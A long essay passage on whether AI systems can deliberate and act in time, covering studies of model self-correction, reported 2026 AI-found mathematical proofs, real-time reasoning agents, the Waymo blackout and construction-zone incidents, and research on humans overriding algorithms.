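Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 problems right at first. It then reflects on all its answers, repairs 6 of the 30 wrong ones and spoils 3 of the 70 right ones. It finishes with 73 right, a net gain of 3. In general,

gain = (1 − a) × ρ − a × δ

where a is the share of answers that are right at first, ρ is the share of wrong answers that reflection repairs, and δ is the share of right answers that it spoils. In the example, ρ is 0.2 and δ is about 0.043.

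The same habit of reflection can lower a better model's score. If the model had got 90 of 100 problems right at first, it would fix 2 of the 10 wrong answers and spoil about 4 of the 90 right ones, a net loss of about 2. At these rates, reflection stops helping once the model's first answers are right about 82 percent of the time. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real models. Reflection tended to do harm where first answers were reliably right, although it remained useful up to a higher level of accuracy on questions that people find difficult.

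In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Jie Huang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to review its own answers to school mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell from 95.5 to 91.5 percent. So few of the original answers were wrong that the review could spoil many more right answers than it could correct wrong ones. GPT-4 also predates reasoning models.

D'Aliberti and Ribeiro later ran a larger test on small models, mainly one with 1.5 billion parameters. After each answer, they asked the model again, adding a sentence that told it to reconsider. Huang, Yu and colleagues instead trained models to judge whether a draft answer was reliable before giving a final one (*REIN*, 2026). The percentages in this table come from the counts these researchers reported.

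| Test | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 70% | 20% | 4% | 3 points |
| Asked to reconsider, mathematics | 32% | 23% | 23% | 8 points |
| Asked to reconsider, cryptic crosswords | 10% | 7% | 62% | 0.5 points |
| Trained to judge its draft (*REIN*) | 77% | 11% | 1% | 2 points |

The model with the largest gain, in mathematics, showed little ability to tell wrong answers from right ones. It changed right answers to wrong ones at the same rate as it corrected wrong ones, and its accuracy rose only because it started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At those rates, a model that was usually right would have become less accurate. The *REIN* model gained less but was far better at telling right from wrong, correcting 82 of 747 wrong drafts and spoiling only 22 of 2,454 right ones. The Dreyfuses had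 this kind of ability in mind when they described experts who sense that something is slightly wrong.

### Does reflection change the answer?

Models that reflect without being asked usually keep their answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models. They used another language model to find every point where a solution stated an answer, and counted everything after the first answer as reflection. More than 90 percent of reflections confirmed the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

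Those gains are more useful than they sound. When Kang and colleagues made one model stop at its first answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7 to 80.9 percent. Reflection had been removing about a fifth of the errors it would otherwise have made, or slightly less if the software sometimes stopped the model too early. A check that confirms an answer can also be useful if it would have caught a mistake.

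The models' choice of what to check is harder to defend. They reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, while the Lichess players spent longer on moves where thinking was worth more.

Each model in this study usually produced more than half of its text before its first answer, and Kang and colleagues did not count corrections made along the way. Their result shows that going back over a finished answer adds little, but not that deliberation as a whole adds little. When they compared two models before and after reinforcement learning, the first answers had improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution from later reflection had grown by only 0.3 and 0.1.

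Reinforcement learning can also have the opposite effect. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) tested models on questions about videos. Reflection made their answers worse before reinforcement learning and better afterwards, but their first answers did not improve. A model rewarded for its final answer gets the same reward for correcting a mistake as for being right at first, so as it gets better at correcting mistakes, it gains less by avoiding them.

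D'Aliberti and Ribeiro looked for changes of approach anywhere in the reasoning, including before the first answer. They used GPT-4o to label more than a million solutions to mathematics problems, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and found such changes in about 6.3 percent. For the smallest model, 2.6 percent of solutions with a change were right, compared with 16.4 percent of solutions without one.

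That comparison exaggerates the harm, because most of the changes came in the sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved anyway. In mathematics the figures were 14 and 33 percent. The gap narrowed to about 8 points when comparing attempts at the same problem. A change of approach may be a sign that an attempt is already going badly, so it may not have caused the failure.

The timing of the changes also seems to matter. According to *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), a single early correction is often compatible with a right answer, while a burst of corrections late in the reasoning tends to accompany a wrong one. The difficulty of the problem may explain both the late corrections and the wrong answers, as with the chess players' longest thinks.

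### People and models given a second look

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) compared people and language models directly. They gave both the same questions, then showed them their answers and asked whether they wanted to change anything. One task had 709 mathematics questions, each asking which of four explanations best matched a given answer. People's average accuracy rose from 83 to 88 percent, while five language models' scores changed by between −1.8 and +0.6 percent of their starting values. In another task, estimating the score that went with a film review, people improved and every model got worse.

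On the mathematics questions, the models changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, so they could often detect doubtful answers. But they frequently replaced one wrong answer with another. Tao and colleagues then told the models whether each answer was right or wrong. A model that ruled out its wrong answer and guessed among the rest would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 was right 41 percent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37 percent, but two other models were right only 17 percent of the time. Detecting an error and finding a better answer are evidently separate abilities.

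The comparison may be biased in people's favor. The participants were non-expert paid workers, and some may have rushed their first answers, which would leave easy mistakes to find. DeepSeek-R1's first answers were right 95 percent of the time, so it had little room to improve. The instructions also asked for agreement or disagreement with the earlier answer, and a more neutral version reduced the harm in the film task.

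An outside check is very useful, but computation alone can also show that a first answer was wrong. Tao and colleagues explain the models' failure by arguing that reflection cannot reduce uncertainty without new information from outside. That can't be the whole explanation, because people in their study improved without any. Similarly, someone who adds up a restaurant bill twice may catch a mistake without learning anything new about the meal, and AlphaGo's search improved its moves using only the rules and its own networks.

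### Something like unease

The Dreyfuses held that experts start to deliberate when a situation makes them uneasy. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found an internal signal in three reasoning models that plays a partly similar role. Between 84 and 89 percent of the models' solutions contained only one distinct answer, which appeared about five to nine times before the model stopped.

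Each time a model stated an answer, Cheng and colleagues asked for its confidence on a scale from 0 to 9. They measured the difference between the model's internal activity when it reported high confidence and when it reported low confidence, then added or subtracted that difference while the model was working. Adding it made the model state about four fewer further answers and write about 1,300 fewer tokens (word fragments). Subtracting it led to almost five more answers and about 2,500 more tokens. Accuracy hardly changed in either case.

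Low confidence therefore helps to cause further checking, much as unease does in the Dreyfuses' account. But if a model's accuracy barely changes when it checks far more or far less, much of that checking is redundant. An expert's unease is also supposed to direct attention to a neglected detail, and the experiment doesn't show that low confidence directs the model to anything in particular.

Almost all these studies used open models whose reasoning is published. Many of the models were small, and most dated from 2024 or 2025. Companies generally don't publish the full reasoning of their strongest models, so outside researchers can't repeat the counts on the systems of late 2026. But those systems' results are public, and in mathematics they include solutions to problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

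### Three results from November 2026

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the hypothesis is that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. If so, the number of primes below a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude.

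The proof was a 17-million-line file written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes how this spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking by hand. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the proof the next day and confirmed that every step was valid.

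Alpöge did more than pose the question. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". But he couldn't produce a readable explanation. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that his attempt ran to more than 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed that version too.

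The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of another long-standing conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November. The conjecture is about two similar quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a square of four numbers, with a and b above c and d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The number of terms grows very quickly in larger squares, but the minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the square's size.

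Both proofs have Lean versions. Leslie Valiant raised the question in the late 1970s, the two companies chose to work on it, and the AI systems produced the proofs.

Aaronson also describes a paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, posted the same day, on finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists already had a method whose average running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, but it relied on random choices. The new method is just as fast without them. The researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own contribution was to verify, simplify and clarify the work.

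Nobody had an answer to copy for any of the three problems, so the AI solutions refute any general claim that solving new problems will be left to people. They don't test whether a machine can decide what the problem is, because people had stated each problem precisely years before. Even when Lean checks a proof, someone has to make sure that the statement at the top of the file really is the Riemann hypothesis.

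The conditions were also very favourable. A failed proof takes time and money but leaves the problem unchanged, so a system can discard thousands of attempts. Stopping a patient's treatment to test an idea changes the patient, and Dodge at Mann Gulch could light only one escape fire. Lean definitively accepts or rejects each step, whereas a nurse may wait hours to learn whether a suspicion was right, and may never find out. Khanna and his colleagues apparently did their checking themselves. A doctor could also check an AI system's suggestion, but would have a patient waiting.

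### Is it deliberative rationality?

AlphaGo works much like the Dreyfuses' chess master comparing two plans. Its policy network proposes moves, its search explores where they lead, and its value network evaluates the resulting positions without reasoning about them step by step. Both networks rely on learned judgement, whereas the programs the Dreyfuses criticised had only rules.

If Stuart Dreyfus was right that emotion matters only while someone is learning a skill, the program's lack of an emotional stake in the game can't disqualify it.

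Reasoning models are harder to classify. Their text looks like calculative deliberation because it proceeds in explicit steps. But a trained network selects each step, and the text doesn't show whether that selection involves anything like a grasp of the whole problem. Restating an answer eight times, as these models tend to do, is a poor fit for the Dreyfuses' definition of deliberative rationality, in which deliberation is meant to test and improve an intuition. The *REIN* model's selective repairs fit better, though they were few.

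The mathematical results surpass what expert deliberation had achieved in these cases. In Schön's terms, this is functional equivalence for problems that can be stated exactly and checked reliably. A 17-million-line proof is, however, poor evidence of phenomenological equivalence. The Dreyfuses' expert sees the situation differently after deliberating well, but Alpöge had a correct proof and still could not explain to other mathematicians why the hypothesis is true.

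## Acting in the time available

The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859, so it hardly mattered how long Claude took to prove it. Most professional problems have to be solved within what Schön calls the action-present, the period in which people can still change the outcome. In *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action*, he says the length of this period depends on the pace of the work and on where a profession draws the boundaries of a task. An orchestra conductor, for example, can treat either a single performance or a whole season as the task.

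What counts as "real time" therefore depends on the work. A system acts in real time if it can notice a problem, decide what to do and do it before the chance has gone. An AI system that needs five minutes to answer would be useless to a lawyer during a courtroom exchange, but more than fast enough for an antitrust case that lasts years. Anyone who claims that machines cannot solve new problems in real time needs to specify how much time the work allows.

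### How fire commanders decide

Firefighting allows very little time for decisions. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience for *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988). The officers described 32 difficult or unusual incidents, in which the researchers identified 156 points where an officer could have acted differently. The officers reported deciding in less than a minute at 78 percent of these points.

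The officers rarely felt they were choosing, though the researchers had expected to hear about hard choices. At 127 of the 156 points, or 81 percent, they recognised a familiar kind of situation and responded as they usually did. They compared options at 18 points, just under 12 percent, and had to invent a response at the other 11.

Klein and his colleagues called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. A commander matches the scene to a familiar type based on the goals, cues such as the colour of the smoke, and what is making the fire spread. The type suggests what will happen next and a list of usual responses, starting with the most typical. The commander considers that response, often by imagining how it would go, and orders it if it seems workable. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it or moves on to the next one. Because the commander considers only one response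 at a time, there is always one ready if time runs out.

In one rescue, a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the supports of a road sign on a highway overpass. The commander first thought of using a standard harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. A standard strap had the same drawback, and he could not think of a simple enough way to use it differently. Then he thought of using the belt that firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders, since it can be fastened from behind. In less than a minute, he had rejected several ideas and found a new use for a piece of equipment.

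The belt was too big, and the woman slipped through it and fell. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. The model explains how someone can reach a workable plan quickly, but imagining a plan doesn't bring a better one to mind. The chess players who were sure of their smothered mate had the same problem, even though they had much more time.

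Because commanders have these expectations, they can also be surprised. One officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire, but the water had little effect. The house was getting very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed because the fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", while the researchers thought he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect did not fit the usual pattern. He had not formed a new view of the problem in Schön's sense, and he did not need one, because leaving was safe whatever the explanation.

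### The fire nobody recognised

One unusual incident, a fire at an oil pumping station, took almost a week to contain, and its scale and problems were new to the local firefighters. The researchers counted it as three incidents, and their figures show that the officers made decisions differently there than at the other incidents.

| How the officers decided | Other incidents (134 decisions) | Oil pumping station (22 decisions) |
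|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and responded as usual | 117 (87%) | 10 (45%) |
| Compared options | 10 (7%) | 8 (36%) |
| Invented a response | 7 (5%) | 4 (18%) |

At the pumping station, the officers nearly always compared options in a group. Some decisions took several hours, and eventually the officers brought in consultants. The Dreyfus model would predict this, since people without relevant experience have to work things out. This was only one fire, and several departments were struggling to coordinate, which would have slowed decisions anyway. But these experts' speed evidently depended on recognising what they saw, so their quick decisions are poor evidence that people are quick when a problem is new.

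The interviews have other limits. The officers were sometimes recalling events from more than five years earlier, and they found it hard to estimate how long a decision had taken. They usually couldn't name an alternative to what they had done, so the interviewers asked what a novice might have tried, and sometimes suggested options themselves. The number of "decision points" is partly the researchers' construction. Two or more people reviewed each analysis, but nobody formally measured agreement between independent coders. The researchers did bias the questioning against their own conclusion by asking first about rules and comparisons, but an officer who remembers no comparison may still have made one without noticing. The study also did not assess whether the decisions were right.

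### What half a second costs

Engineers call the delay between an event and a system's response its latency. A car on a motorway at 30 metres a second travels 15 metres during a half-second delay, but only 60 centimetres if its controller responds in 20 milliseconds. Such a controller is a trained network that converts sensor data directly into steering and braking. It is fast for the same reason as the chess network that plays without searching ahead, but it cannot pause to check whether it has interpreted the situation correctly.

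A reasoning model produces its reasoning one token at a time. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, measured about 0.047 seconds per token for DeepSeek's models. At that rate, a model produces about ten tokens in half a second. A modest 1,000 tokens of reasoning would take 47 seconds, during which a car on a motorway, moving at about 30 metres per second, would travel 1.4 kilometres. Faster chips shorten the delay, but a model would have to run about a hundred times faster to produce those 1,000 tokens in half a second.

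Drone racing shows what a fast controller can do without any such reasoning. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported that their drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It took about 40 milliseconds to respond to what it sensed, compared with about 220 for expert pilots. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at an event in Abu Dhabi. These races require action in real time, but they did not present Swift with a new problem, because it had practised the same course repeatedly in simulation. Its developers said it could fail if the surroundings looked very different from those it had trained in. They also had not trained it to recover from a crash, whereas a human pilot can carry on after a collision if the drone still works.

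### Thinking while the world moves

Most tests of AI agents, including ARC-AGI-3, wait for the agent to act. Wen and colleagues built three games that keep running while it decides. In Freeway the player crosses lanes of traffic, in Snake the food disappears after a while, and in Overcooked the player shares a kitchen with a partner who acts independently. The game advances after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the model has chosen an action. If it hasn't, the player by default keeps moving in the same direction or, in Overcooked, stands still.

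One study compared an agent that answered within every step with one that reasoned for as long as it needed. As the games got harder, the fast agent's average score fell from 0.89 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Snake, it went for the nearest food and trapped itself. The slow agent scored 0.92 with plenty of time, but only 0.05 when the game moved eight times as fast. Its plan in Snake didn't account for the snake's movement while it was reasoning, so it crashed into a wall when it followed the plan.

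Their solution, AgileThinker, runs two models at once. One reasons continuously about the longer term. Towards the end of each step, the other reads the latest state of the game and whatever the first has written so far, then picks a move. AgileThinker's score fell only to 0.50 on the hardest games and to 0.58 at the fastest pace. The design resembles Klein's commander, who always has an action ready and improves on it if there is time, although Wen and colleagues say they have no evidence that it works as people do.

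AgileThinker again did best in all three games when they were run by the clock. But each step lasted six minutes, in which the car on the motorway would cover almost 11 kilometres. The experiment is a good test of whether a design can cope with an environment that keeps changing, though it isn't evidence that these models could have driven a car.

Robot makers use a similar division at much higher speeds. In February 2025 the company Figure described a humanoid robot with a large model that interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second, and a small network that controls the movements 200 times a second. Figure said its robots could pick up thousands of household objects they had never encountered. Two months later another company, Physical Intelligence, showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, and acknowledged that it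 often made mistakes. Both accounts come from companies describing their own products. Tidying a kitchen also involves little time pressure, because the dishes stay where they are while the robot works out what to do.

One weakness of AgileThinker is that its designers decide how to divide the time between thinking and acting, and the best division differed from game to game. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, instead used reinforcement learning to train a single small model to divide the time itself, on Snake and on Frogger, another game about crossing traffic. During training, they kept the game running while the model reasoned and inserted each new state into the model's text, so that it could revise its reasoning partway through. They began with a slow game, allowing 1,600 tokens between its moves, and gradually sped it up. The table gives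 the scores for Snake, including a version the model had not trained on.

| Training and test | 200 tokens per step | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waited in training, familiar versions | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Game waited in training, new version | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Game kept moving in training, familiar versions | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Game kept moving in training, new version | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

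A model that learned in a game that waits for its move does very poorly in one that doesn't, and practice under time pressure corrects most of that. The last two rows bear directly on the claim that problems that are both new and urgent will remain for people to handle. The model lost only 0.05 points on the new version of the game with 200 tokens per step, but 0.25 with 50. In this game, the model could manage novelty or time pressure alone, but the two together lowered its score more.

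Reasoning still helped models handle new versions of the games. A model that Schneider and colleagues trained to act without any reasoning scored 28 percent lower on new versions than on familiar ones, averaged over both games and every pace. The reasoning models' scores fell by at most 10 percent on the same average. The novelty was mild, however, because the new versions were variants of the same games, such as Snake. The model had only four billion parameters, and a stronger one might need fewer tokens to reach a good decision, or might take longer to generate each one.

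### Dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had prepared its driverless taxis there to treat a junction with failed traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that a choice was safe. With so many lights out at once, a backlog of requests built up, and the cars waited in the road.

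*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator by the agency that runs the city's streets and buses, gives the figures Waymo disclosed. The company had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and they stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. The car eventually drove on in 96 percent of these cases, leaving about 64 cases in which someone may have had to fetch it. One stopped car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed a city bus or tram for 41. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold.

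A small shortage of staff can cause long waits. Suppose the remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and 50 arrive each minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait five minutes. These numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it had for each car. On an ordinary day, few cars need help at the same moment. The blackout made hundreds of them request the same check at once, so a check that would have delayed a single car only briefly caused long delays across the fleet.

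Fortune (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, a retired Carnegie Mellon professor who works on the safety of self-driving cars, blamed operational management rather than the cars' software. That is fair for the junctions, where the software could generally work out what to do. But the software also determined what a car did while it waited for an answer. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, discusses this in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a self-driving car should reach when it cannot continue, and Smith has argued for four years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. The fire officer in the hot, quiet house could get his crew out without understanding the fire, but a car that stops in a traffic lane has no such safe default, because it may be blocking an ambulance.

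Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it had fewer cars. After the blackout it began sending the whole fleet information about power cuts, so that a car could tell when a dark signal was part of a wider outage and proceed "more decisively". In Klein's terms, Waymo gave its cars a new type of situation to recognise. According to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, the company apologised at a hearing in March 2026. It said it had also adjusted the driving system, trained its hotline staff further and set up a way to deal with the most urgent problems first. People worked out these changes after the event, which makes them reflection-on-action by the company rather than reflection-in-action by a car.

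Waymo's next difficulties were with construction zones and flooded streets. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that Waymo issued a recall in June after cars drove past closed ramps into construction sites. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the problem recurred, and that the state barred the cars from its freeways from 11 November after three of them entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 despite earlier corrective action. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. A week later, Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, described cars blocking traffic during a storm because they could not get through flooded streets.

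During the blackout, cars stopped to request help at junctions they could mostly handle, while at the construction sites they drove on when they should have stopped. Making a car more decisive helps in a blackout but could lead to more mistakes at construction sites, unless the car also gets better at distinguishing the two situations. None of these reports includes figures on how often human drivers make the same mistakes, and some certainly drive into floods and closed lanes. A handful of incidents is also weak evidence about the safety of a service that had covered more than 100 million miles by the end of 2025. But faster reactions would not have kept the three cars off the closed section of Highway 101, because they first had to recognise that it was closed.

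## Who handles the exceptions at work

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars referred uncertain junctions to remote staff. Many plans for AI at work likewise give ordinary cases to machines and unusual ones to people. But someone first has to pick out the unusual cases. If the machine does this, people see only the cases it flags, and GPT-5.5 missed almost a third of the medical questions that had no correct option. If people do it, they have to review the machine's ordinary decisions too, and override the ones they think are wrong. Psychologists have studied such overrides since the 1950s, with mostly discouraging results.

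### The professor's broken leg

Paul Meehl's 1954 review found that formulas usually predicted better than clinicians, but he also made the best-known argument for overriding a formula. In a 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, he imagined a sociologist who uses a professor's age, academic subject and introversion to predict whether the professor will go to the cinema tonight. The formula gives a 90 percent chance. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible sociologist would drop the formula. Broken legs are so rare that none of the 750 people in the sociologist's data had one, so the formula doesn't account for them.

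In a broken-leg case, a person knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. Meehl's example is persuasive because the fact is certain and leaves little doubt about what will happen. A clinician's feeling that a patient is somehow different has neither advantage. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) and concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and make more wrong changes than right ones. In one study they described, a formula for diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests diagnosed 83 percent of new cases correctly. Experienced clinicians got 58 percent right from the same tests, and 75 percent when they could also see the formula's answer, which was still worse than if they had simply copied it.

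The psychologist Gordon Allport had objected in 1942 that frequencies don't apply to individuals. If 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he argued, a particular delinquent does not have an 80 percent chance of reoffending, because the pattern of his own life will determine whether he does. Meehl agreed that every case is unique, but replied that a person who doesn't know all the causes still has to decide. He gave the example of being forced to play Russian roulette. Anyone would choose a revolver with one loaded chamber over one with five, even though they would pull the trigger only once.

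### Why good reviewers make things worse

A reviewer can be very good at spotting exceptions and still increase the number of errors. Suppose a formula decides 1,000 cases and is wrong only in the 20 that are true exceptions. A reviewer checks every decision, catches 90 percent of the exceptions and wrongly overrides 5 percent of the other 980 cases. That makes 18 correct overrides and 49 mistaken ones, so only 27 percent of the overrides are correct. The formula alone would have made 20 errors. With the reviewer there are 51, counting the 2 missed exceptions and the 49 mistaken overrides.

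| Ordinary cases wrongly flagged | Correct overrides | Errors in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | None | 20 |
| 5% | 18 of 67 | 51 |
| 2% | 18 of 38 | 22 |
| 1% | 18 of 28 | 12 |

The reviewer helps only when the false alarm rate is below about 1.8 percent. The rarer the exceptions, the lower that rate has to be, because the reviewer has more ordinary cases to get wrong and fewer exceptions to catch.

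This count treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. If missing an exception does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a mistaken override (49 divided by 18), even the reviewer in the second row is worth having. A neonatal nurse who suspects an infection can ask for a blood test, and a false alarm does little harm. A judge who wrongly overrides a recommendation to release someone puts that person in jail. People's exceptions are therefore more useful when an override prompts another check than when it is final.

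Meehl's formula for predicting whether a professor would go to the movies could not use the fact that he had broken his leg, because it had no input for it. If the notes mention the leg, a language model can work out that the professor will probably stay at home, but it can't use a fact that nobody has recorded. The argument for having people handle exceptions therefore depends on what they can see or find out that the system can't, and on whether they can tell decisive facts from merely striking ones.

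### Judges who overrule an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines real bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm there estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested for a new crime before trial. It recommends release or detention, and the judge decides. By law, the judge may consider only facts that bear on the same risk.

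Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient judges released some of the kinds of people whom strict judges detained. The researchers used these differences to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved, then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Matching the release rates keeps a judge's leniency from being mistaken for worse prediction.

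On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 percent. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of judges did worse than it and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent made overrides that were no better than random.

The successful judges had about as many years of experience as the others, so a court could not identify them by seniority. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the facts on file in much the same way, but they differed in how they used facts the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the successful judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also overreacted to vivid events. They detained more low-risk people after hearing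 a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

So broken-leg cases exist in bail, and a minority of judges recognise them. This result comes from a single city and depends on estimates of what detained people would have done, although several other estimation methods gave similar results. Bail decisions are also hard to learn from, because judges never find out how detained defendants would have behaved and so lack part of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought intuition needs.

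Other professions show the same pattern, with exceptions. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring in which managers who often overrode a test ended up with worse recruits. In another study they cite, most of the departures doctors made from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But they cite evidence that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

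The most encouraging case for people comes from child protection. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff didn't know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and the family's records, which gave them some independent grounds for doubt that a reviewer with only the score would have lacked.

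### Two heads and one decision

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

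The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. The person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems. One experiment shows the contrast clearly because it used the same screens and pool of participants, and an equally accurate AI, for different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the pair 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the pair 69 percent.

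Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well also know when to trust themselves. That would explain the judges too. It is a problem for anyone who hopes people will go on correcting AI as it improves, because each improvement adds to the tasks that AI does better than people. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

Almost all these experiments predate capable language models, and about 85 percent of the results concerned choosing from a fixed set of options. In the few where people had to write or design something, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though the gain could have been due to chance. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the job in advance. The meta-analysis also leaves out tasks that neither could do alone, where working together would be most worthwhile.

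Later medical trials tested language models. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 percent, barely more than the 74 percent scored by those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the unaided doctors. In a 2025 trial by Selin Everett and colleagues, with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each gave an independent opinion, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 82 to 85 percent this way, compared with 75 percent using ordinary reference tools. The AI alone scored 90 percent, but the difference between that and the scores of clinicians who used it was small enough to be chance.

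People may contribute more as one vote among several than as the final judge. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and machines made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. Nobody in such a group has to recognise that a case is an exception. A doctor's vote still improves the result when the models have missed something, and the group can outvote the doctor when he or she is wrong. However, the study used only written cases, and making decisions by vote would be hard on a hospital ward.

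### AI against professionals

If the stronger party should generally decide, we need to know which party is stronger. People seem likely to be stronger in emergency medicine, where doctors have to act on little information. Peter Brodeur, Adam Rodman, Arjun Manrai and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 models with two experienced hospital doctors, using the records of fewer than 80 patients at a Boston emergency department. They used each record as it stood at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient, when an emergency doctor saw the patient, and on admission. Other doctors graded the diagnoses without knowing who had made them.

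At the first assessment, the model gave the right diagnosis or something very close for about two-thirds of patients, compared with about 50 and 55 percent for the two doctors. The model's advantage was greatest at this stage, when the least information was available, and shrank as more was added to the records. This is the opposite of what the claim about people and novelty would predict.

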